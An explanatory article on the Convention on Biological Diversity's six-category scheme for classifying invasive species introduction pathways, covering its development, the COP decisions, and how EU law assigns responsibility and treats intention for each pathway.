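# Pathway classification frameworks for biological invasions

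## What is an introduction pathway, and what are the six categories?

An introduction pathway is the process by which a species gets from one region to another because of something people do. For example, a shrub from a garden centre may seed itself in nearby woods, or a ship may take on water containing larvae in one harbour and pump it out in another. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty to protect biodiversity, sorts pathways into six categories: release, escape, contaminant, stowaway, corridor and unaided. Governments and researchers use these categories to record how species arrive and to choose which pathways to act on first.

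### Alien and invasive species

An alien species is one that human activity has moved outside its natural range. "Non-native", "exotic" and "introduced" mean the same thing. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, counts a species as alien only if people were involved in the movement itself. A native species that expands its range on its own does not become alien, even if climate change made the expansion possible and even if the species transforms the ecosystem it enters. IPBES does not count farm goats as invasive while people keep them, but it does count goats that have formed wild populations outside their natural range.

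Most alien species have no documented record of harm. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 that have become established somewhere in the world, with about 200 new ones each year. Studies show negative impacts for more than 3,500 of them, from 6 per cent of established alien plants to 22 per cent of invertebrates, and the true numbers are probably higher. These species have contributed, alone or alongside other causes, to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions, and Roy and colleagues put the worldwide cost of invasions in 2019 at more than $423 billion.

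*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* describes two competing meanings of "invasive". Many ecologists call an alien species invasive when it spreads quickly and far from where it arrived, whatever its effects. The CBD, the World Trade Organization and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) use the word only for species that do harm. Policy on pathways follows the second meaning and defines an invasive alien species as one that harms nature, the economy or people. Because harm may take years to show, assessors often take a precautionary approach and list a species before the proof is complete, as IPBES notes.

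### The stages of an invasion

Ecologists commonly divide an invasion into four stages, with barriers that a species has to get past along the way.

1. Transport: people, or something people built, get the organism past a geographic barrier such as an ocean or a mountain range.
2. Introduction: the organism enters the new environment. If people meant to keep it in a cage, a pond or a field, it first has to get out.
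3. Establishment: the organisms survive and reproduce over several generations, until the population sustains itself.
4. Spread: the population disperses from where it started and copes with the conditions it meets further out.

Many invasions stop partway. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* stresses that some introduced populations never establish, and some that establish never spread. Real invasions are also less orderly than this sequence. *The spread of non-native species*, a recent review, points out that biologists have no widely accepted threshold for how much expansion counts as "spread", and argues for moving beyond the linear model. The linear model still works well enough for pathways, because a pathway is mostly about the first two stages: how the organism crossed the barrier and how it got loose on the other side.

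Whether an introduced species establishes depends partly on propagule pressure, which is the number of individuals that arrive and how often they arrive. A propagule is anything that can start a new population, such as a seed, a larva or a pair of birds. A harbour that receives a thousand larvae every week is under more pressure than one that receives a thousand once. IPBES reports that, where the environment is suitable, establishment becomes more likely as the total number of arrivals rises. One reason is that a larger founding group carries more genetic variation, and so has a better chance of adapting to local conditions. A busy pathway also keeps adding individuals to a population that might otherwise have died out.

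### Pathway and vector

The European Commission's *Guidance for interpretation of the CBD categories of pathways* (2020) distinguishes between "pathway" and "vector", though people often use the terms interchangeably. It defines a vector as the physical carrier in or on which a species travels, such as an aeroplane or a ship. It uses "pathway" more broadly to cover the geographic route, a built corridor such as a road or canal, and the human activity behind the movement. *Crossing Frontiers in Tackling Pathways of Biological Invasions* (Essl, Bacher and colleagues, 2015) treats the vector as part of the pathway, which consists of the carrier and its route.

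When a mussel larva travels in ballast water, which ships pump into their tanks for stability, the tank of water is the vector and the movement of ships between two ports is the pathway. One ship can serve several pathways on a single voyage. It might carry caged parrots for the pet trade in its hold, insects in a consignment of potted trees, and barnacles on its hull. Recording only "by ship" therefore omits most of the information a regulator would need.

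### From three mechanisms to six categories

The CBD's *Pathways of introduction of invasive species, their prioritization and management* (2014) starts from three broad mechanisms of arrival: the import of a commodity, the arrival of a means of transport, and natural spread from a neighbouring region. The six categories describe these mechanisms in more detail.

The six categories are grouped by how a species arrived: with a commodity, on a means of transport, or by natural spread. A species imported as a commodity is a release if it was meant to live free, or an escape if it was meant to stay in confinement but got out. A species that arrived unintentionally in or on a commodity is a contaminant. One that arrived on a means of transport is a stowaway. Natural spread falls under corridor if the species used something people had built, or unaided if it spread without such help from a region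 where people had already introduced it. The CBD divides the six categories into 44 subcategories, including fur farms and ballast water.

| Mechanism | Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded good | Release | People put the organisms into nature on purpose. | Cane toad in Australia |
| Traded good | Escape | People bring the organisms in on purpose to keep them in confinement, and they get out. | Muskrat in Britain |
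| Traded good | Contaminant | The organisms travel in or on a traded good without anyone intending it. | Citrus longhorned beetle on imported maples |
| Means of transport | Stowaway | The organisms travel on or in a means of transport, whatever goods it holds. | Brown tree snake in Guam |
| Natural spread | Corridor | The organisms move by themselves along built infrastructure that they could not have spread without. | Silver-cheeked toadfish in the Mediterranean |
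| Natural spread | Unaided | An alien species spreads naturally from a region where people had already introduced it. | Raccoon dog in Europe beyond the former Soviet Union |

The cane toad is the textbook example of a release. People took it from the Americas to Australia, Hawaii and Puerto Rico to eat farm pests, and it was first recorded in Australia in 1935. They intended the toads to fend for themselves. TDWG's *Pathway Controlled Vocabulary List of Terms* (2025), a standard vocabulary for biodiversity databases, defines a release as an organism that people set free in a natural or semi-natural environment to live there without further human aid.

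Muskrats, by contrast, were meant to stay in captivity. Fur farmers brought these North American rodents to Britain, where some escaped and bred in the wild. A campaign that ended in the late 1930s eradicated them. The category depends on why people brought the organism in, so some classifications seem odd at first. If an owner releases an unwanted pet terrapin into a pond, the European Commission classifies this as an escape, because the terrapin was imported to be kept in a tank.

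The citrus longhorned beetle reached Europe with living maple trees from China. Its larvae feed inside the wood, and this dependence on the traded trees makes the beetle a contaminant. Essl and colleagues describe a correspondingly narrow response in Europe, which banned maples from China for several years.

The brown tree snake turned up in Guam in the late 1940s or early 1950s, most likely after hiding in military cargo. It had no comparable tie to that cargo and could have hidden just as well among other goods. Roy and colleagues attribute the global extinction of the Guam flycatcher to the snake, along with the loss or steep decline of many other resident birds.

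In a corridor introduction, a species travels through infrastructure under its own power, and it could not have made the journey without that infrastructure. For example, the silver-cheeked toadfish, a poisonous pufferfish, swam from the Red Sea into the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal. A barnacle that goes through the same canal on a ship's hull is a stowaway, and TDWG tells database managers to record it as one.

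"Unaided" is the most misleading of the six names because it describes only how a species spreads by itself after people have introduced it somewhere else. About a century ago, people released the raccoon dog, a fur animal from East Asia, in the European part of the Soviet Union. It then spread into several other European countries, mostly on foot. Its pathway is classified as release in the places where people released it and as unaided in the countries it later reached by itself. If it had travelled all the way from East Asia without human help, it would not be an alien species and the scheme would not apply.

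The European Commission reaches the same six categories through a different order of questions, which is easier to use when classifying a single record. It first asks whether people transported the species or it dispersed on its own. If it dispersed on its own, the next question is whether it used an artificial corridor. If people transported it, the next question is whether they did so intentionally. Intentional imports are then divided by whether people wanted the species in the wild or in confinement, and unintentional ones by whether the species had an ecological tie to the goods or organisms it travelled with. This order groups contaminants with stowaways as accidents of transport, whereas the CBD's three mechanisms group contaminants with releases and escapes as by-products of trade in goods. Both groupings are reasonable, but the Commission's draws attention to the carrier and the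 CBD's to the trader.

### One species, several pathways

The categories describe arrivals, so a species that arrives more than once can fit more than one category. The toxic alga *Alexandrium catenatum* may have reached France with imported oysters, which would make it a contaminant, or in ships' ballast water, which would make it a stowaway. The evidence is indirect because people don't see a single-celled organism arrive, and it could have come by both routes. In such cases, the European Commission has assessors repeat the questions for each possible arrival and record every pathway that fits.

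A species can also change pathway as it spreads. Growers in Europe and North America introduced the harlequin ladybird, an Asian beetle, to eat aphids in glasshouses and orchards. It then flew into surrounding regions, and people also accidentally moved it as a contaminant and as a stowaway. The ladybird has therefore spread by at least four pathways. Roy and colleagues observe that some of the most troublesome invaders arrive repeatedly and by several pathways, which limits what any single control can do. For example, inspecting oysters would not have kept the alga out of France if ballast water was also bringing it in.

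### Why the route is worth knowing

A government can act on a route before anyone knows which species will come along it. A rule that ships must treat their ballast water applies to everything in the tank, including species not yet recorded as a problem. A blacklist covers a species only after somebody has noticed it, worked out that it does harm and added it to the list, and by then it may be breeding in the harbour. Most attempts to eradicate or contain marine invaders have failed, according to Roy and colleagues, who rate prevention and preparedness as the most cost-effective options overall. Late action sometimes works on land. Of the eradication attempts made on 998 islands over the past century, 88 per cent succeeded, chiefly against vertebrates such as rats and goats. But islands are small and bounded, and rats are easier to find than larvae. Knowledge of individual species is still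 useful when the route is known. The ban on Chinese maples came about because inspectors knew which beetle they were worried about, and Essl and colleagues want prevention to combine controls on pathways with protocols for individual species.

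## How was the scheme developed, and what did governments adopt?

A group of ecologists developed the six categories because they wanted a classification that lawmakers could use. In *Grasping at the routes of biological invasions* (2008), Hulme and colleagues noted that a global database of invasive species listed almost 30 pathways, while the CBD recognised only intentional and unintentional introduction. They judged both unsuitable as a basis for law.

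Two categories are too few because no single rule can cover every unintentional introduction. Stopping larvae carried in ballast tanks requires water treatment, for example, while stopping muskrats from escaping fur farms requires better fences. A list as long as thirty categories tends to mix activities, carriers and goods, so one arrival can fit several categories and a new kind of trade may fit none.

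Hulme and colleagues instead worked from the three mechanisms of arrival, which gave them five pathways of introduction plus "unaided". For each pathway, a different party, such as an importer or a ship operator, is best placed to prevent the arrival. They also wanted one scheme for all kinds of organism, since each kind tends to arrive in its own way. The CBD later repeated their observations that people associate releases with vertebrates, escapes with plants and contaminants with invertebrates, and that pathway assessments often ignore corridors and unaided spread.

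### From the 2002 principles to the 2012 request

The CBD's member governments make decisions at regular meetings of the Conference of the Parties (COP). In 2002 the sixth COP adopted Guiding Principles on invasive species, which divide introductions into intentional and unintentional, the division that Hulme and colleagues criticised. The principles recommend that governments require authorisation, based on a risk analysis, for intentional introductions. For unintentional ones, they recommend laws, regulations and agencies with suitable responsibilities, and list activities to watch, including fisheries, horticulture, shipping and tourism.

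Escapes are hard to classify as intentional or unintentional, because people import the species deliberately but may not intend it to reach the wild. Biological control is also hard to classify, because people release the organism deliberately but may not intend it to spread as far as it does. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis on pathways for the introduction of invasive alien species* (2014) acknowledges that in many cases intentional and unintentional introductions cannot be separated, and that even global databases checked by experts do not record intention consistently.

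One government's representative formally objected when the COP adopted the principles and argued that it could not legitimately adopt a text over a formal objection. Later CBD documents that cite the 2002 decision carry a footnote about the dispute.

Over the next decade, the CBD's meetings and expert groups named many more pathways. One expert group's list included "conveyances", hull fouling, civil aviation, military activities, emergency relief, tourism, canals and pets. Later COPs added biofuel crops, hunting, safari parks and online marketplaces. The International Plant Protection Convention, a separate treaty on plant pests, had its own headings for wood packaging and grain. By 2014 the CBD secretariat described the terminology as inconsistent and overlapping.

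A shared list became more urgent in 2010, when governments adopted the Aichi targets, a set of biodiversity goals for 2020. Target 9 committed them to identifying and ranking pathways and having measures in place to manage them. Countries can rank pathways using their own lists, but they cannot compare rankings if those lists differ.

In 2012, governments asked the Executive Secretary of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), who heads its staff, for a preliminary list of the most common pathways, criteria for ranking them, and a range of tools for managing them. This request for a common list is in paragraph 25(b) of decision XI/28, *Invasive alien species*. (Many CBD decisions on this subject have the same title, so people cite them by number. The first part of the number identifies the meeting of the Conference of the Parties, or COP, and the second identifies the decision.) Much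 of the discussion behind the decision concerned gaps in international standards for pets, aquarium species, live bait and live food.

### The 2014 note and its 44 subcategories

The Executive Secretary responded in June 2014 with a note to the CBD's scientific advisory body (UNEP/CBD/SBSTTA/18/9/Add.1). IUCN's Invasive Species Specialist Group had developed the classification with the UK's Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, the agricultural research organisation CABI and other partners. They compared the pathway lists in three existing databases and in the scientific literature, used the 2008 categories as the upper level, and arranged 44 subcategories beneath them.

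Much of this work involved fitting the old headings into the new scheme. "Conveyances" became the stowaway category, and tourism became part of a stowaway subcategory for people and their luggage. The scheme dropped military activities and emergency relief as headings because each can involve several pathways. For example, a food aid shipment might carry weed seeds as contaminants in the grain or a spider as a stowaway in the container.

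The specialists decided that online marketplaces make introductions more likely but are not themselves a pathway. This fits the rest of the scheme, since a pond plant bought online escapes the same way as one bought in a shop. However, the same group called internet trade an emerging pathway in a follow-up analysis for the October COP.

| Category | Number | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 | Biological control; erosion control and dune stabilisation; fishery in the wild; hunting; landscape, flora or fauna "improvement"; conservation or wildlife management; release for other uses, such as fur or transport; other intentional release |
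| Escape | 12 | Agriculture, including biofuel crops; aquaculture and mariculture; botanical gardens, zoos and public aquaria; pets and domestic aquarium or terrarium species; farmed animals; forestry; fur farms; horticulture; ornamental purposes other than horticulture; research and captive breeding; live food and live bait; other escape |
| Contaminant | 10 | Nursery material; bait; food; contaminants on animals; parasites on animals; contaminants on plants; parasites on plants; seed; timber trade; habitat material, such as soil |
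| Stowaway | 11 | Angling and fishing equipment; containers and bulk cargo; aeroplanes; ships and boats, apart from ballast water and hulls; machinery and equipment; people and their luggage; organic packing material, especially wood; ballast water; hull fouling; vehicles; other means of transport |
| Corridor | 2 | Interconnected waterways, basins and seas; tunnels and land bridges |
| Unaided | 1 | Natural spread across borders of species introduced through the other five pathways |

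Ships have three subcategories, so a record can distinguish larvae in ballast water from barnacles on the hull and rats in the hold. A beetle in timber is a contaminant because timber is itself the traded good, but the same beetle in wooden packaging is a stowaway because packaging can accompany any goods. Release, escape and stowaway each include an "other" subcategory, but contaminant does not. The note defines the six categories but gives little more than a label for most subcategories, and researchers have since criticised some of the boundaries between them.

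The level of detail was a compromise between the needs of different users. According to the October analysis, someone assessing the risk from a particular pest may need to know how much of a commodity a country imports and how heavily it is infested. A border inspector needs enough detail to decide which goods to search first, while a legislator may want categories that match legal liability. The specialists considered the two-level scheme adequate for broad decisions but possibly too coarse for risk assessment, and expected users to add finer levels beneath the subcategories.

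### The trial on three databases

The specialists first checked whether existing records fit the scheme. They used the Global Invasive Species Database (GISD), which covers species known to be invasive, and DAISIE, an inventory of alien species in Europe. The CBD reported in June 2014 that 99 per cent of the GISD data and 81 per cent of the DAISIE data matched the new categories and subcategories directly. Experts had to review the rest because the databases defined those pathways differently. They found that the scheme covered every pathway in both databases.

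This result is good evidence that the scheme is comprehensive, but weaker evidence that people can apply it consistently. The specialists were translating old labels into new ones, and an old label could have been wrong. The exercise did not test whether two people would independently assign the same species to the same subcategory.

In October, the Convention on Biological Diversity published a larger trial covering three geographic scales:

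| Database | Area | Size |
|---|---|---|
| GISD | World | 800 major invasive species |
| DAISIE | Europe | More than 40,000 introduction events involving over 13,000 alien species |
| Non-Native Species Information Portal | Great Britain | Nearly 3,000 alien species |

Escape was the most frequent category in all three datasets. Stowaways were relatively frequent in the global data, and corridors were more frequent in the European data than in the other two because many marine species have entered the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal. Accidental transport mattered more for arthropods, algae and fungi than for plants and vertebrates, and more in the sea than on land.

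The specialists called these results preliminary, with good reason. The GISD lists only species known to be invasive, while the other two databases include alien species with no record of harm, so a difference between the global and European results could come from the choice of species as well as geography. The June note also warned that the data might underrepresent marine species, which would make corridors look rarer than they are. The databases combine old and recent arrivals, so hunting still appears as an important reason for introducing vertebrates even though its role has declined.

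The trial used a slightly different scheme from the one in the June note. It left out the unaided category because the CBD's definition of "introduction" covers only movement by people. Its charts also have separate entries for the military and for acclimatisation societies, the clubs that once imported foreign plants and animals to enrich the local wildlife, and neither entry is among the 44 subcategories. The trial showed that one classification could support comparisons between global, European and national data, but it did not test the finished list.

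### What the twelfth COP decided

Governments considered the scheme at the twelfth Conference of the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), held in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in October 2014. They agreed on decision XII/17, *Invasive alien species*. Researchers often write that the CBD "adopted" the scheme, but the decision's wording is weaker.

In paragraph 6, the COP "calls upon" CBD members and "invites" other governments to consider a list of actions "on a voluntary basis" when they write, update or carry out their strategies on invasive species. Item (d) is to use the June note's categorisation of pathways, its advice on ranking them and its overview of management tools. Because the actions are voluntary, a country that classifies its pathways differently breaks no commitment under the decision.

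In item (e), the COP asked governments, on the same voluntary terms, to identify and rank their pathways, taking into account which organisms arrive, how often, how much harm they do and how the climate may change. It set no formula for weighing these factors. The COP also invited the IUCN group to "continue and complete" its pathway analysis, which suggests governments regarded the work as unfinished.

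The 2014 scheme is voluntary, but it can become the standard if enough people use it. In decision 14/11 of 2018, the Convention on Biological Diversity issued voluntary guidance on avoiding unintentional introductions through trade in live organisms. The guidance defines its scope by reference to the "CBD pathway categorization", so a reader needs the 2014 scheme to know which pathways the guidance covers.

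### Developments since 2014

People who tried to use the subcategories needed more explanation than the 2014 note gave. In 2017 IUCN prepared guidance for the European Commission on interpreting the categories, and the Commission published an EU edition in 2020. This guidance sets out the sequence of questions for classifying a single record.

In December 2022, governments replaced the Aichi targets with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030. Target 6 keeps the aim of identifying and managing pathways, and adds that countries should reduce by at least 50 per cent, by 2030, the rates at which known or potential invasive alien species are introduced and become established. Measuring progress towards this target requires dated records of arrivals. The target does not require any particular classification of pathways, but a common one makes it easier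 to see which routes account for a rise or fall in arrivals.

At the sixteenth COP, in Cali, Colombia, governments endorsed further voluntary guidance to support Target 6. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Invasive alien species* (2024), or decision 16/18, urges countries to use this guidance within their capabilities and in line with their priorities. The guidance recommends concentrating on the most important pathways, defined as those that pose the greatest risk or offer the greatest opportunity to prevent it, so a moderately risky pathway could come first if it is easy to control. The decision also notes a particular need for better data from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, regions that two of the three databases in the 2014 trial did not cover.

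The CBD's scientific advisory body drafted the next decision in Panama City in October 2025. The draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Invasive alien species* (2025), encourages governments to collect and share better data on pathways of introduction and spread, especially through international and online trade. It proposes no change to the six categories. Negotiators had not yet agreed on several passages, including every new task for the secretariat, and left them in square brackets.

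The seventeenth COP took up the subject in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) lists invasive species among the matters delegates settled on 23 October. Hetq's *Первая неделя COP17*, an Armenian news report on the first week, describes measures similar to those in the draft: better data on how species enter and spread, scientific guidance on early detection, and an online forum for sharing experience. Governments made the work conditional on funding.

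The COP also reviewed progress on the framework as a whole. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), the world is off track to meet the 23 targets by 2030. EconoTimes reports that nearly 90 per cent of the CBD's 196 members had set national biodiversity targets, but fewer than half of the targets members had assessed were on track.

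## Who is responsible for each pathway, and how does human intention matter?

To reduce introductions, a government has to decide whose behaviour to regulate. Hulme and colleagues named a responsible party for each pathway and argued that human intention varies by degree. A law with one rule for deliberate introductions and another for accidental ones will therefore be hard to apply to the many cases in between.

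### Intention as a gradient

Hulme and colleagues used the example of a garden pond with alien plants in it. A flood might wash some of the plants into a river, or the owner might weed the pond and throw the surplus into a stream. Only in the second case does the owner choose to put living plants into running water, though probably just to get rid of them. Both arrivals count as escapes because the owner acquired the plants to keep in a pond.

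Other cases fall between the flood and the weeding, such as when someone digs a pond on a flood plain or leaves weeded plants on a riverbank where the next heavy rain will carry them off. The Convention on Biological Diversity noted in 2014 that some escapes result from careless or irresponsible behaviour, while in others the risk is intrinsic to the facility. A fish farm with open cages in a river, for example, will probably lose some fish even if its staff do everything right.

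The six categories also run roughly from most to least intentional. A person who releases an animal wants it in the wild, whereas a fur farmer wants to keep it. An importer of infested maples wants the trees but not the beetles, and a ship operator or canal builder has no interest in organisms. Unaided spread requires no action by anyone on either side of the border.

Intention is hard to determine partly because a single introduction can involve several decisions. A person decides to buy an organism, then how to keep it, and later perhaps how to dispose of it. The CBD scheme records dumped aquarium fish, like unwanted terrapins, as escapes, but a court may care more about how the fish got out than about why someone imported them. The *Pet Code of Practice* from OATA, a British trade association for ornamental fish, avoids the distinction by stating that no pet should ever be "released or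 allowed to escape".

### A responsible party for each pathway

Hulme and colleagues also matched each responsible party with a type of regulation.

| Category | Responsible party | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The applicant who wants to release the organism | A permit that depends on a risk assessment |
| Escape | Importers and keepers | Screening before import, and secure keeping |
| Contaminant | Exporters | Clean goods |
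| Stowaway | Carriers | Clean ships, aircraft, vehicles and containers |
| Corridor | Developers | An environmental impact assessment before construction |
| Unaided | Possibly the state that the species spreads from | None agreed, because state liability is an open question |

The table makes practical sense because each party has control while prevention is still fairly cheap. A nursery that exports maples can inspect or treat thousands of trees in one place, whereas someone who buys a single tree has little chance of noticing a larva inside the trunk. A ship's operator controls its tanks and hull regardless of who owns the cargo. A developer can add a barrier to a canal during the design stage.

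An authority can refuse a permit, which should prevent the release entirely. Cleaning goods and ships only lowers propagule pressure, because some organisms usually get through.

Some of these responsibilities are hard to enforce. The exporter of a contaminated tree is usually in another country, so the importing government has to rely on certificates from the exporter's government and on turning away bad consignments. When an animal escapes, the importer may have sold it years ago, and its keeper may have bought it second-hand.

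Responsibility is hardest to assign for unaided spread. Article 3 of the CBD makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states, but it sets no procedure for claiming compensation when an alien species crosses a border. A neighbouring country invaded by raccoon dogs, for example, could blame the original release in the Soviet Union, a state that no longer exists, or whichever country failed to stop the animals at the last border, though that country may never have wanted them either.

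### What the law covered in 2008 and what it covers now

Hulme and colleagues used the European Union as their case study. In 2008 its law was strongest on contaminants, because farmers had long needed protection from crop pests and livestock diseases. It was weakest on corridors and unaided spread. Some rules covered releases and escapes, but they varied by country and type of organism.

| Category | EU law in 2008 | EU law in 2026 |
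|---|---|---|
| Release | Weak: countries had to regulate releases, but each did so in its own way | A ban on releasing listed species; mostly national rules for others |
| Escape | Weak: import bans on a handful of species, and permits for alien species in fish farms | A ban on keeping listed species, except under permit in closed facilities; mostly national rules for others |
| Contaminant | Good for pests and diseases of crops and livestock, weak for other organisms | Health certificates for almost all imported living plants, and national plans for cleaner goods |
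| Stowaway | Partial: treatment rules for wood packaging, but the ballast water treaty was not yet in force | Ballast water treaty in force since 2017, and national plans for cleaner vehicles and equipment |
| Corridor | Weak: impact assessments for large canals, with no specific rule on alien species | Much the same, but building without consent can be a crime if it does serious damage |
| Unaided | Almost nothing | Duties to contain species and warn neighbours, with no liability between states |

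The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) made the largest change. It applies mainly to invasive species on a common EU list, which people may not intentionally import, keep, breed, transport, sell, use or release.

The regulation is stricter on releases than the 2008 table by Hulme and colleagues, in which applicants seek permits to release organisms. Under the regulation, no permit can authorise the release of a listed species. The regulation also shifts risk assessment from applicants to the European Commission or a national government, which assesses a species before it is listed, so nobody has to show that an unlisted species is safe before releasing it. The EU ban therefore does not cover species that nobody has assessed, and only other rules, mostly national ones, restrict their release.

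For escapes, the regulation comes close to what Hulme and colleagues proposed. Countries can issue permits for research, for conservation outside the species' natural habitat and, if unavoidable, for making medicines. Any other use needs the Commission's approval and a compelling public interest. The permit holder must keep the organisms in a closed facility with qualified staff, mark the animals where appropriate, and prepare a surveillance system and a contingency plan that covers eradication. If an organism escapes, the holder must carry out the plan immediately and may lose the permit.

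The regulation's bans on intentional acts apply to anyone, but national governments must prevent unintentional introductions, including those caused by gross negligence. A haulier who unknowingly carries a listed insect breaks none of the bans. Whether the haulier has any duty depends on how the national government meets its own obligation, for instance through the action plans that the regulation requires for important accidental pathways.

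The European Union now requires some cooperation between its members on unaided spread. A member state that finds a newly arrived listed species must normally start eradicating it within three months of reporting it. If the state shows that eradication is impossible, too costly or too harmful, it must still contain the species so that it does not spread to other members. When a listed species is likely to cross into another member state, the states where it lives must warn the other member states and the Commission. They only have to "endeavour to inform" countries outside the EU. None of these rules entitles a country to compensation when its neighbour fails to contain a species, so state liability is still an open question.

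### Intention in criminal law

The EU has since added criminal penalties. *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* (Pereira, 2024) lists the introduction or spread of alien species among the offences missing from the EU's 2008 directive on environmental crime. Most member states had until May 2026 to write the new directive into national law, but Denmark and Ireland remain under the 2008 version.

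The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) distinguishes between intention and serious negligence. Breaking one of the regulation's bans is a crime if it is intentional and causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial environmental damage. The maximum prison sentence for this offence must be at least three years, or at least eight if, for example, the offence destroys an ecosystem of considerable size.

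Under the directive's minimum rules, serious negligence is enough for a crime only when someone breaches the conditions of a permit. A laboratory that holds a permit for a listed crayfish and leaves a tank unsecured could therefore face prosecution. A traveller who carelessly carries the same species' eggs on wet fishing gear would not, unless a member state had created its own offence. This distinction is reasonable because the laboratory knew what it had and agreed to contain it. But it means criminal law has little effect on contaminants and stowaways, because people usually don't know they are carrying anything.

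A company can be liable if poor supervision by one of its managers made an employee's offence possible. The directive's definition of a "legal person" excludes states and public bodies that exercise state authority, so the directive cannot determine who is responsible for unaided spread. In the corridor pathway, a developer who deliberately builds a project without the required consent commits a crime if the project causes, or is likely to cause, substantial damage. This offence does not cover a developer who gets consent for a canal, even if alien species later swim through it.

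### Does intention make a pathway easier to control?

Human intention does not determine how easily governments can control a pathway. If it did, releases would be the easiest to control, followed by escapes, because in both cases somebody chooses to acquire the organism and the law can require that person to ask permission first. Hulme and colleagues agreed that releases and escapes should be the easiest to regulate, but found that they were not.

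Releases by pet owners are hard to police because inspectors cannot visit every owner. Defra, the UK's environment ministry, reports a survey in which 2 per cent of people admitted that they would release a pet they could no longer look after. Surveys of aquarium owners cited by SAVA (2023), a South African veterinary association, found that 2 to 10 per cent had deliberately released unwanted fish. The true shares may be higher, because people don't like admitting to this. Defra also reports that 21 per cent of UK households, about six million, had an indoor fish tank in 2023, so even a small share of owners is a lot of people.

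*Invasive aquatic pets* (Patoka, Magalhães and colleagues, 2018) concludes that regulations on the aquatic pet trade have also rarely had the desired effects. Everyone in this trade handles live animals on purpose, so lack of intention cannot explain the failure.

Ship operators do not mean to carry larvae in ballast water, but every large ship has a registered owner and has to call at ports, where an inspector can board it. Responsibility for a canal is even more concentrated. Nobody builds a canal to move fish between seas, but it usually has a single developer who needs a government's consent, and the government can refuse or insist on a barrier. The government loses this chance once the canal opens, because fish can then swim through without any further human action.

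These examples suggest that intention matters less than how many people a government has to supervise and whether they all pass through some point where it can check them. This would also explain differences within a single category. Few public agencies want to release beetles for biological control, and those that do can apply for a permit. Far more anglers want a new fish in their local lake, and each can carry it there in a bucket without being checked. A firmer test would compare how much arrivals fell on each pathway after governments regulated it.

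Intention still matters in a narrower way, because people can apply for permission only for introductions they plan. Permits therefore suit releases, while accidents call for routine precautions such as fences and cleaning. Intention can also increase the risk of invasion. An angler who expects to be refused a permit may stock a lake secretly, and will probably choose healthy fish and bring enough of them to breed, which is less likely to happen by accident.

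### Making the polluter pay

If permission is hard to enforce in advance, a government can instead charge people for the damage afterwards. Hulme returned to the six pathways in *Invasion pathways at a crossroad* (2015), with one example of each:

- Release: "assisted colonisation", in which conservationists move a species to a new area to help it survive
- Escape: pets and aquarium species
- Contaminant: parasites and diseases of wildlife
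- Stowaway: organisms on tourists' clothing and equipment
- Corridor: shipping canals and other navigation routes
- Unaided: spread across national borders

He expected tourism, the pet trade and infrastructure projects to speed up introductions, particularly in emerging economies. He argued for "polluter pays" laws and better enforcement and compliance.

A garden centre earns money from every pond plant it sells, but if a plant chokes a river, the public pays to clear it. Because the plant's price leaves out this cost, the garden centre sells more risky plants than it would if it had to pay. Charging the seller or keeper would give them a reason to be careful and help pay for eradication.

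EU law includes the principle but does little to apply it to escapes. Under the 2014 regulation, governments "shall aim to recover" the costs of preventing and repairing damage from invasive species. The clause does not specify who should pay or require governments to succeed. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the clause in its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). The EU rules are more specific for border checks on goods associated with listed species. The importer pays the costs of the inspection and of any breach found, unless the member state decides otherwise. This is easy to enforce because the importer and the goods are known.

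The EU also has a general law on paying for environmental damage, the Environmental Liability Directive of 2004. adelphi, a German research institute, explains that government agencies identify who is responsible and make sure that party carries out or pays for the repairs. The agency has to show intent or negligence unless the activity is on a fixed list. That list includes work with genetically modified organisms but not the keeping of alien species, so an agency would have to prove that a garden centre was at fault. According to EEB (2025), a network of European environmental groups, the directive covers commercial activities and applies only once there is a causal link between the activity and the damage. It therefore does not cover private pond owners.

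The causal link is especially hard to prove for escapes. Suppose an alien pondweed blocks a river. An agency would have to show that the weed came from one particular pond, when dozens of households upstream may have bought the same plant from the same shop. Genetic tests may not help, because growers often produce pond plants from cuttings, which are genetically identical. Even if the agency found the right pond, the plants in the river would look the same whether a flood had carried them there or the owner had thrown them in. The owner's intention could decide the case, but there may be no evidence of it.

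Time adds to the difficulty because a plant population can grow for decades before anyone notices the harm, whereas a chemical spill usually becomes more dilute. The directive does not apply to damage if more than 30 years have passed since the event that caused it. By then, the plant may have done far more damage than one pond owner could pay for. Responsibility is easier to prove when few people keep the species. For example, a muskrat found next to the only fur farm in the area probably came from that farm.

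Marking animals would help with this. Perry and Farmer (2011), in *Reducing the Risk of Biological Invasion by Creating Incentives for Pet Sellers*, propose penalising the owners of newly released animals and responding rapidly to new invaders. An inspector can trace a microchipped python to its owner, but not a snail or a floating fern, so this approach suits a few large animals better than the plants in the pond example.

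Another option is to collect the money before anything escapes. In the British Ecological Society's *New policies needed to stop invasive plants jumping the garden fence*, Hulme says that most sales bans come only after a plant has already escaped from gardens. The article suggests stricter risk assessment of garden plants, perhaps with an industry levy. A levy doesn't require anyone to prove who caused a particular invasion, but careful sellers pay as much as careless ones. Perry and Farmer suggest lowering the tax on the pet industry as problems diminish, which would give the industry as a whole a reason to improve. A single shop would have less reason, because if it stops selling a risky species, it loses those sales but shares any tax cut with its competitors.

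## How reliably can a species be assigned to a pathway?

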